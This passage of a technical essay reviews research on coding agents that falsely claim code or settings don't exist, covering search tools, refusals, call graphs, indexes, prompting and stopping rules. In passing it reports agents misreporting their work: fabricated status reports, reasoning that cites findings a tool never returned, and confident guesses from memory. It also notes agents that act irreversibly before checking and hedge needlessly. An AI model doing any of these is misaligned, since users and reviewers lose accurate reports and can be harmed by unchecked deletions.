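The overall rate was 14.1%. The rows differed in more than status because, unlike a server error, a redacted or corrupted value gives the model something to repeat. Empty results are a fairer comparison with the errors because they contain no value either. The rate was 8.1% for empty results and zero for errors, but the 8.1% is only seven of 86 responses. One model produced all these responses and a related model labelled them, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

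The 8.1% is also far below the 41% of SilentProbe runs that ended in a claim of absence, and differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. "None" is a natural answer to a question about how many people match a search, but not to one about an account balance. A question about whether a project has a retry setting is more like the search question.

Sethi and colleagues then told the model to start its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". This cut dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.87%. When they told the model to check the output but didn't give it a failure status to report, the rate fell only to 4.5–6.5%.

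Their instruction treats every empty result as a failure, which would be wrong when a complete folder listing comes back empty. A code search tool therefore needs one status for a complete search that found nothing and another for a search that failed or was incomplete.

### When the tool refuses to answer

Many search tools never return an empty result. They rank passages by how well they match the query and return the best few, even if none contains the answer. Semantic code search often works this way.

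Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if such a tool refuses instead. They took 557 questions that an agent could answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question once with the full collection and once after removing the supporting articles and any other passage containing the answer. The instructions told agents to respond "unknown" if they could not answer, which was the desired response in the second case.

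The researchers knew which questions were missing their passages, so in the main test the tool refused for exactly those questions. The refusal used one of five wordings, one of which still included the irrelevant passages. The table shows how often three of the seven agents (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered "unknown" on average when the passages were missing.

| What the tool returned | Answered "unknown" |
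|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
| All of that, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

Wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% when the search tool returned an explanation instead of irrelevant passages. An empty list did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from removing those passages. Grep already returns nothing when nothing matches, so refusing to return results would help mainly with ranked search.

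Wording mattered more for Haiku. On one of the two question sets, it answered "unknown" 25.3% of the time after an empty list, 34.2% after the explanation and 69.6% after the advice.

The warning did little because the agents still relied on the passages they saw. The similar names in the retry example could mislead an agent in the same way. It might mistake `rate_limit` for the setting the user wants, so the tool should clearly separate such suggestions from its matches.

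Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, so the explained refusal raised their rate of "unknown" answers only from 1.4% with ordinary results to 3.2%. They were right about 39% of the time despite having no supporting passage. An instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives at the start) to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer worked better, raising the rate to 17.3%. With the same instruction, the three agents in the table answered "unknown" only 32.3% of the time, far less often than with the refusal.

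Search-R1, a small model whose training rewarded only exact correct answers, output "unknown" less than 1% of the time. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had not returned. This is consistent with the explanation that training rewards guessing.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to code, because the questions were about encyclopedia facts, many of which a large model has learned. Sonnet and Opus can't have learned a private project's settings, so they might respond to a refusal there, or they might guess.

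Answering "unknown" is also different from denying that something exists. Chandradevan and colleagues measured whether agents abstained, which the instructions let them do by answering "unknown". A coding agent that reads "No reliable results were found" could say that it doesn't know whether the project has a retry setting, or that there is none. The first answer would count as a success in this test, and the second is the error that a better search tool should prevent.

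### Tools that can give a complete answer

An agent can say with more confidence that something does not exist if it uses a tool that lists everything of one kind. Each tool below can give a complete answer to a narrow question if set up correctly.

| Tool | Question it can answer completely | Where it stays blind |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol table (a list of the names that the code defines) | Do the indexed files define anything called `retry_limit`? | Names that the program builds while running, and files outside the index |
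| Language server | Which code in the project refers directly to this function? | Calls through constructed names, mentions in comments, and other projects |
| Compiler | Can this line of code use this name in this build? | Other builds, and names that the program looks up while running |
| Package registry | Does this registry currently list version 3.0? | Private registries, deleted versions, and versions published elsewhere |
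| The program's own list of options | Which options does this version document? | Hidden options, and those from plugins that are not loaded |

A compiler for a language such as Go or Rust rejects a line that uses an undefined name, so an agent can test for a function by compiling a call to it. If compilation fails, the function may still exist in a part of the project that the file hasn't imported. In Python, the agent would normally have to run the call to test for the function.

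The program's own list of options comes closest to answering the question in the running example. With the other tools, the agent needs a name to search for, but an agent reading the list can recognise the right option from its description. For example, `git help --config` prints all of Git's available configuration variables.

### Code that seems to have no callers

Claims that code is unused are hard for these tools to check. A static call graph maps which functions call which, and is built without running the program. If no path leads from the program's starting point to a function, the analysis marks that function as unreachable.

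In *When Static Reachability Says No*, Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026) checked reports of unreachable functions by running two Python programs. The analysis tool Joern had found no path to 123 of the 134 functions in asciinema, a terminal session recorder, but 113 of those 123 ran. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

Joern had missed calls in which the program passes a function or class as a value, and calls that Python makes implicitly, for example when code reads certain attributes. A few missing links had large effects, because functions that can be reached only through a missing link are missed too. Adding four links made 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable.

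The researchers chose programs for which Joern's results differed from a handmade call graph, so these rates are probably much higher than usual. They still show how badly wrong a "no callers" result can be. *PyFlow* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps: Python lacks the type information needed to work out most calls before the code runs.

An analysis tool can also signal this kind of miss. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried a rule that changed "unreachable" to "unknown" where the graph looked incomplete. It caught 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five cases where the function contained a possible security problem. A reader who trusted those five results would have stopped looking at code that does run.

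*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) proposes warning the user about the specific code that a tool can't analyse. It describes a Java program that creates an object from a class name held in a variable. The analysis tool OPAL misses the resulting call and gives no sign that its call graph is incomplete. If OPAL flagged that line, an agent could report that it had found no callers but that the line might lead to one.

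### What agents gain from these tools

Agents tend to solve slightly more tasks when they have such tools. *SWE-Master* (2026) gave two models access to a language server on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. MiniMax-M2.1 solved 70.4% of the tasks, up from 68.4%, and GLM-4.7 solved 67.6%, up from 66.2%. These gains of about ten and seven tasks could be due to chance.

Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Isn't Memory*, found a larger effect from an index of a project's text, its meaning and the calls between its functions. Their coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 50.4% of tasks with the index and 41.9% without it. A different agent, which relied on text search, solved 45.3%, not a statistically significant difference from the indexed agent. The researchers work for the company that makes the indexed agent.

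Neither study counted false denials. The closer of the two is *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (Xu, 2026), which asked Claude Opus 4.8 to list every call to each of five functions in a Python library. All the calls it listed using a language server were real, compared with 76% using grep. But it found only about two thirds of the actual calls with either tool, so an agent can miss calls even when it has a tool designed to list them. Xu attributes the omissions to the agent not being thorough, though five functions are too few to be sure.

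A language server can also return an incomplete list. In Xu's study, the language server Pyright returned only a function's definition when the agent searched from that definition before the server had read the other files. Waiting 40 seconds made no difference. After the agent's tools opened all the source files, the same query returned 14 results. An agent that received the first answer could easily have decided that the function was unused.

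Even with its index ready, the language server did worse than grep at renaming a function everywhere. Opus completed all the renames with grep but only 83% with the best version of the language-server tool. One failure was a missed comment, which grep finds because it searches all text. So the two tools complement each other, and *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026) recommends telling agents which tool suits which question.

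One comparison that did record denials, *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), had four models answer questions about 15 Python repositories. Agents with a semantic index answered 65.2% correctly, compared with 46.2% for agents that delegated the work to a subagent with text search and file reading.

The choice of search method made little difference to how often agents claimed that the requested code did not exist. They did so in 94 runs with the semantic index and 84 with the subagent, or about 3% of all runs in each case. These claims made up a larger share of failures with the index (14.9%) than with the subagent (8.5%), mainly because agents with the index failed less often.

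That 3% is closer to a false denial rate for coding agents than the figures from databases and academic references are. The denials were presumably false, since every question had a reference answer about the code. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because the researchers classified only the runs that failed outright.

### Longer outputs, false refusals and stale indexes

More informative results take up more of the context window. In Xu's test, the agent used 19% more tokens to list the calls to a function with a language server than with grep, partly because the server returned only locations and the agent had to open the files. Returning the line of code with each location reduced this problem in the renaming tests.

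Moving long output to a file has a drawback too. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator that produced very long reports. Some agents got the report directly, shortened if necessary, and others got a table of contents from which they could open sections. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but those with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often. An agent given a path to the full list of matches may therefore not use what is in it.

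A notice of skipped files could also make agents too cautious. Most projects have some ignored folders, so the notice would appear after nearly every search, and an agent might start to answer "unknown" no matter what it searched for. To limit this, the tool could name only the skipped folders that might contain an answer. For instance, it could leave out a folder of images when the agent is looking for a setting.

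Signalling a miss is harder for ranked search tools, because they must determine whether their results contain an answer. In Chandradevan and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, the best of the realistic detectors was a language model that judged each passage. On one question set, it refused at least once in 61% of the unanswerable cases, but also in 28% of the answerable ones. If 90% of users' questions had an answer in the index, about 81% of the cases with a refusal would be answerable. A detector based on search scores refused in only 5.4% of answerable cases but caught only 16% of the unanswerable ones.

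False refusals can lower accuracy. When the language model was the detector, Haiku got at least one false refusal on 51.7% of the answerable questions in the other set, and its accuracy on them fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

A code index can become wrong when the code changes, without any error. *CodeNib* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that updates only the affected parts of an index. All 24 updates in the second test finished without an error, but only 13 produced the same index as a full rebuild. The paper also compared a stored index with a live language server, and the answers matched for 705 of 940 requests. In most of the mismatches for Python and C/C++ references, the stored index returned only some of the live server's results. Such omissions can make code that is in use look unused.

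CodeNib records the project version from which it built each index. A search tool could return that version with its results, so that an agent could see when the index is older than the code. This would not have revealed the 11 faulty updates, because they were labelled with the right version. To catch those, the agent would have to use a positive control from the changed files or search the files directly.

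## Instructing and training agents to search before denying

When a search tool reports what it skipped, the agent still has to decide where to look next and what to tell the user. To find `maxAttempts` in the running example, it has to correct both its search term and its choice of folders.

### A procedure for the retry setting

An agent could take these steps before it says that something doesn't exist:

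1. Describe the thing by what it does, then list names a programmer might have chosen. The agent here wants a value that limits how often the program retries a request, so it might try `retry_limit`, `max_retries` and `maxAttempts`. The pattern `retr(y|ies)|attempt` matches all three if the search ignores case.
2. Decide where the thing could be, and note the version of the project. A retry setting could be in the source code, a configuration file, an environment variable or an installed library.
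3. Search those places and read all of the output. The better pattern still finds nothing in the example, because the tool skips `config`.
4. Run a positive control. The agent has already seen `timeout` in a file in `config`, so it searches for `timeout` with the same options. The search misses it, so the agent includes ignored files, repeats step 3 and finds `maxAttempts`.
5. If there is still no match, use a route that doesn't depend on guessing the name, such as reading the configuration files or printing the program's settings.
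6. Claim only what the search can support.

Step 5 is necessary even after a successful control. If the setting were named `persistence`, the pattern would miss it even in a folder that the tool searches correctly, but an agent reading the file would probably recognise it from the comment beside it.

The wording in step 6 depends on how far the agent got. These examples include the commit ID `4f2a91c`, which identifies a saved version of the project, so that the user can repeat the search on the same files.

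| What the agent has done | What it can say |
|---|---|
| Searched once for `retry_limit` | "No match for `retry_limit` in `src/`, `tests/` or `docs/` at commit 4f2a91c. I haven't searched `config/`." |
| Searched every file for several names, with a successful control | "No file at commit 4f2a91c contains 'retry', 'retries' or 'attempt'. The limit could have another name or come from a library." |
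| Read the complete list of settings that the program loads | "The program has no setting that limits retries. I read all 42 settings that it loads at commit 4f2a91c." |

Anthropic recommends similarly limited wording for work with long documents. In its example, a model reviewing a privacy policy first extracts the relevant quotes, or writes "No relevant quotes found" if there are none. This wording limits the claim to the document and leaves open what the company does with people's data.

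### Search records that a reviewer can check

The user can more easily check an agent's claim that something does not exist if the agent keeps a record of its search. The essay *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* comes with a workbook that produces such records for four made-up chat messages. Each record gives the search terms, the number of messages, the messages returned and whether the output is complete. It also includes a hash, a code computed from the messages that changes if anyone edits them.

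A separate program checks each record against answers that the author fixed before writing the search. It accepts an empty result only if there is also a record of a successful control search with the same filters. If someone replaces the four messages with four others, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

The workbook's nine cases include some of the faults that mislead agents. In one, an output limit cuts the results of a search for `alpha` to the first of three matches. The record marks the output as incomplete, and the checker draws no conclusion about absence from it. In another, a search of a channel that doesn't exist returns an error, whereas the real chat workspace returned an empty result for an invalid filter. The author also planted eight faults in copies of the programs to test whether the checks would catch both lost results and a checker that wrongly rejected the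 one correct empty result.

For a coding agent, the record could contain the search pattern and options, the folders, the commit and the number of files searched. A reviewer could then repeat the search, but would still have to judge whether the agent had chosen sensible names to look for.

The essay gives five rules for agents and reviewers:

- Say which search returned nothing, and what it searched.
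- Establish the limits of the claim by reading the source itself over a stated range, or by running a complete search of a named set.
- Run a positive control through the part of the query that might be faulty.
- Compare the results with and without the filters, and check whether any item that disappeared should have stayed.
- When a tool shortens its output, get the rest before saying what it lacks.

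The fourth rule needs care, because a filter that removes a result may be working correctly. If the date filter is set to January 3, it should remove a message from January 2. Removing a result is a fault only if the result meets the filter's conditions.

Before acting on a "not found" finding, the author asks the agent which search it ran, what complete source or range the search covered, and which item known to exist the same search had found. If the agent can't answer, the author sends the finding back.

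### What developers tell their agents

Developers already give agents instructions that partly cover absence claims. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a prompt for coding agents that tells the model never to speculate about code it has not opened and to read any file the user mentions before answering. This should prevent many denials made from memory.

The block lets the model skip the investigation if it is "certain of the correct answer". This exception is risky because a model whose training ended before version 3.0 of a package was released can be certain that the version doesn't exist. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. The block also doesn't specify how thorough an investigation has to be, and the agent in the running example did investigate, but only with one bad search.

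Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also recommends instructing agents to check every claim in a progress report against a tool result from the same session. Anthropic reports that this "nearly eliminated fabricated status reports" in its tests, but gives no figures. Those reports were about work the agent had done. The instruction may help less with claims that something does not exist, because an empty search result is also a tool result, and an agent could cite it and pass its own check.

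*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that occasionally proposed changes to files it had never read, so its developers revised the prompt to require the model to read every file before changing it.

Neither of Anthropic's guides reports a measured effect on false denials. The nearest measurements are from CROWN-QA, where a rule about when to answer "no" reduced unjustified denials in small models but sometimes made them too cautious.

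Developers are shortening their instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises starting with the smallest prompt that does the job instead of carrying over old instructions. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations could have missed a rise in false denials, because an agent that wrongly concludes a function doesn't exist can write a duplicate that passes the tests.

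Anthropic also moved its instructions on verification into skills, which are files the agent loads when needed. This saves space, but an agent that is confident a setting doesn't exist may not load a verification skill.

A broad instruction to check everything can lead to excessive checking. Anthropic warns that phrases such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" now make some models call tools too often, and that Opus 5 checks its work excessively when told to verify it. A narrower rule that applies only when the agent is about to deny something might avoid this: "Before you say that something doesn't exist, look for it under more than one name and by more than one route, and say where you looked."

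A team can put such a rule in its project's instruction file, usually `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` for Codex. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code inserts this file directly after the system prompt, with a statement that the file's contents override any default behaviour. The model receives the project's code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

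This makes agents likely to follow a search rule in the file, but it gives an old finding the same weight. If someone writes "this project has no retry setting" in the file, agents may still believe it after a colleague adds one. The file should therefore contain the rule but not the results of past searches.

The team may also need to retest its rule when the agent changes. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. The built-in instructions changed from release to release, mostly out of the user's sight. In one request from Claude Code, the user's sentence made up 0.03% of the text.

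### Saying "no" only after a complete listing

A developer can specify what an agent must check before it says that something does not exist, instead of leaving the model to judge whether it has searched enough. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) do this in *Knowing When to Yield* for a simulated household robot that receives corrections from a person who may be wrong. Their system, GAVA, treats missing evidence as "unknown". It concludes that an object is not in a container only if the agent has inspected the container, the simulation has returned a complete list of its contents, and the object is not on the list.

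In one example, the person says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot goes there and finds the cabinet closed, so it can't yet tell whether the claim is true. It opens the cabinet, sees only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim. A list of file names in a repository is like the closed cabinet. It doesn't show whether a retry setting exists, because the setting would be inside one of the files.

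The conclusion applies only to that cabinet. In GAVA, the robot seeing an object in one place also doesn't establish that the object is missing from another, because the simulation can list one object under two overlapping places. Similarly, finding the definition of `send` in one file doesn't show that `send` is unavailable in another file, which may import it.

GAVA judged every correction in the test accurately when its inspections were complete. Cheng and colleagues point out that this confirms only that the rule works as designed, because the simulation's lists are always complete. Code search tools don't guarantee complete results.

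A source may also be too long to read in one go. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in the logs of agents that work together. Suppose a purchasing agent learns that someone has withdrawn approval for an order and must cancel it by a deadline. If the log shows no cancellation, either the agent didn't cancel the order or the cancellation wasn't logged.

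Their system, CAVERT, uses a language model to read the log page by page. If the model finds no cancellation on a page, that result applies only to that page. To conclude that the agent never cancelled, CAVERT needs a "negative certificate", which requires a completed review of every page, no cancellation on any of them, and a deadline that appears in the log. It also needs separate evidence that the log would have captured a cancellation. Without all of this, the verdict is "undetermined". Yu and colleagues give the example of a one-page log in which an agent breaks a rule. Changing the number of completed reviews from one to zero changes the verdict from "violation" to "undetermined".

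A coding agent could list every file where a setting might be and mark each one as it reads it. If it hasn't found the setting and any file remains unread, it should answer "I don't know yet".

CAVERT gave the right verdict on 87.1% of 720 runs, compared with 80.6% for a language model that had the rules in its prompt. But the certificate is only one part of the system, and it depends on the model reading each page correctly. In a further test with some of the evidence removed from the logs, CAVERT reported no violation in 25 of the 76 cases where the right verdict was "undetermined", which is itself an unsupported absence claim.

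Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when a log omits one kind of evidence, such as whether an agent received a message. They used 398 pairs of runs in which one run had met its duty and the other had not. In 328 pairs, removing the evidence made the two records identical, so nobody could have told them apart, however carefully they reasoned. A coding agent has the same problem if a summary of its conversation keeps "no retry setting found" but drops the search term and the folders it searched.

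### Training an agent to check the right version

Training can also teach an agent where to look. *CRJudgeBench* tests whether agents can tell correct code-review comments from plausible but incorrect ones. It contains 1,199 comments on changes to popular open-source projects, 435 of them incorrect. Reviewers wrote 65 of the incorrect comments, and the researchers created the other 370 by altering correct ones, for instance by replacing "not used" with "used", changing a function's name or moving the comment to a different place in the change.

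The agent gets the project as it was before the change, with the change in a separate patch file. It can run searches and tests before deciding whether the comment is correct and attached to the right file.

In one training example, a reviewer had written "Unused import" about a line that loads the library `react-router`. The agent displayed the patch, but the tool cut the output off after 8,000 characters, before reaching the file the reviewer had commented on. The agent wrote that the patch contained no change to that file. It then searched the file for `react-router`, found nothing, and was about to reject the comment on the grounds that the import didn't exist. The patch had added the import, so the agent had searched the version from before the patch.

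The agent's instructions stated that the patch was not yet applied, that the tool shortens long results, and that "Missing evidence is not proof of an error." This case shows that an agent can falsely claim something is absent even when its instructions include the relevant warnings, but one case doesn't show how often instructions fail.

At this point a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as a teacher. It had the correct verdict but was not allowed to reveal it. It proposed that the agent search the patch for the section about that file, and this search revealed the import. The researchers trained the agent on many such next steps and call the result Sentinel. It is based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model.

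The researchers then tested Sentinel and six other models on 359 comments that were not in the training set, 130 of them incorrect:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Correct comments accepted | Incorrect comments detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 76.60% | 98.69% | 37.69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70.47% | 98.69% | 20.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.13% | 98.69% | 11.54% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.46% | 97.38% | 9.23% |
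| Qwen3-Coder-30B, before training | 56.82% | 87.77% | 2.31% |

An agent that accepted every comment would have scored 63.8%, and GPT-5.5 barely beat that. Sentinel detected 49 of the incorrect comments but missed 81. GLM-5.3, the best of the other models, detected 27. The scoring was generous, because a model also got credit if it corrected the comment's mistake while working and then accepted the corrected version.

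Training also reduced the number of correct comments the model rejected, from 28 of 229 to three. The import example is an error of this kind, so some of the improvement may come from fewer false absence claims. The benchmark doesn't count these claims separately, though, and three of the untrained models also rejected only three correct comments.

### When to stop searching

An agent can always search once more, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. GAVA compares the penalty for another check with the expected penalty for answering or asking without checking further. In the saltshaker example, the claim was as likely to be true as false, so either answer had an expected penalty of 0.5. The penalty was 0.25 for asking the person and 0.10 for opening the cabinet, so the robot opened the cabinet. Cheng and colleagues chose these penalties themselves.

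They also gave GAVA statistics on where objects usually are, so it could skip some checks. This reduced the average interaction cost, which counts the robot's actions and its questions to the person, by 0.49 in 340 new scenarios, but it also led to four factual errors. A coding agent takes a similar risk when it skips a search for a retry setting because similar projects rarely have one.

For an agent that is about to deny that something exists, another search is worthwhile if:

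**probability that it exists × recall of the next search × harm of a wrong denial > cost of the search**

The left side is the harm the agent can expect to avoid by searching again. Suppose the effort of one search counts as 1 unit of harm. A wrong denial might do 10 units if it leads to a duplicate setting, and 1,000 if it leads someone to delete a function that customers use. The table continues the earlier example, in which the probability before searching was 0.6 and each independent search had a recall of 0.8.

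| Empty searches so far | Probability that it exists | Harm avoided by one more search, if a wrong denial costs 10 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 1.8 | 185 |
| 2 | 0.057 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

The agent should stop after two searches in the first case and five in the second. But if all of its searches skip the same folder, it should switch to a different tool.

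Agents often fail to make that switch. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven models general-knowledge questions and a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The models recognised 97–100% of the failing tool's results as useless, but most kept searching until they ran out of steps. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped searching and gave an answer for only one of 284 questions. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

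The researchers then offered four open-weight models a second search tool that worked, and suggested they use it when the first didn't help. Two models switched after the first useless result. By the fourth action, the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had switched on only 17% and 49% of questions, respectively.

A stopping rule in the prompt helped only partly. The models reliably stopped in response to the evidence only when the harness enforced the rule, which it did by allowing only an answer after five useless results. Enforcement also raised Haiku's success rate, averaged over working and failing searches, from 50.1% to 59.8%.

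In the tests by Yu and colleagues, forcing agents to check also worked better than warning them. When CAVERT found an agent relying on outdated information, blocking the agent's next action until it had read the current state raised scores by 17.7 percentage points more than a warning in the prompt did.

A harness for coding agents would need a different rule from the one that Zhang and colleagues enforced. Their models could sometimes answer from memory, but a coding agent can't do that for a private project, so forcing it to answer could produce the false denial that the rule should prevent. The harness could instead disable a search tool that keeps returning nothing and require the agent to list or open files. It could also send back to the agent any final message that says something doesn't exist when there is no record of a search for it.

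The order of checking and acting also matters. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to carry out, and the other had a small change, such as a broken tool or conflicting evidence, that made it wrong to proceed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models did so in fewer than half. Models that were better at completing tasks were not much better at recognising when to hold back.

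Some agents recognised the problem only after they had acted. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first and then discover that no window seat was available. A coding agent makes the same mistake if it deletes `export_pdf` and only then searches for code that calls it.

### Whether careful wording passes the work to the user

An agent that follows all this advice could become tiresome. If it ends every answer with "but I may have missed something", the user has to do the agent's searching. Li and colleagues raised the same objection to the hedged answers in SilentProbe.

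The best remedy is for the agent to do any check it can do quickly. An agent that says "I haven't searched `config/`" is being honest, but it could search the directory with one more tool call. It should ask the user only about places it can't reach, such as a production server. For example, it could say, "I found no retry limit in the project. Does your server set `APP_RETRY_LIMIT`?" The user may be able to answer that in seconds, whereas a general warning gives them nothing specific to check.

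Once the agent has read a complete list without finding the item, it should say "no". The instruction in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* also calls for stating verified results "plainly without hedging". An agent that still says "I couldn't find one" after reading all 42 settings withholds an answer the user could have relied on.

A warning also does little good if nobody acts on it. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* describes a note that listed two unpublished drafts as old copies of published articles and marked them for deletion. This error was the reverse of a false denial, because the note claimed that published copies existed when they didn't. The note included a warning that nobody had independently confirmed an earlier check, but the warning didn't lead anyone to open the files, which were clearly marked as drafts. The drafts, some 16,000 words in all, were saved by a later search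 that found neither of them in a list of the author's 454 published posts.
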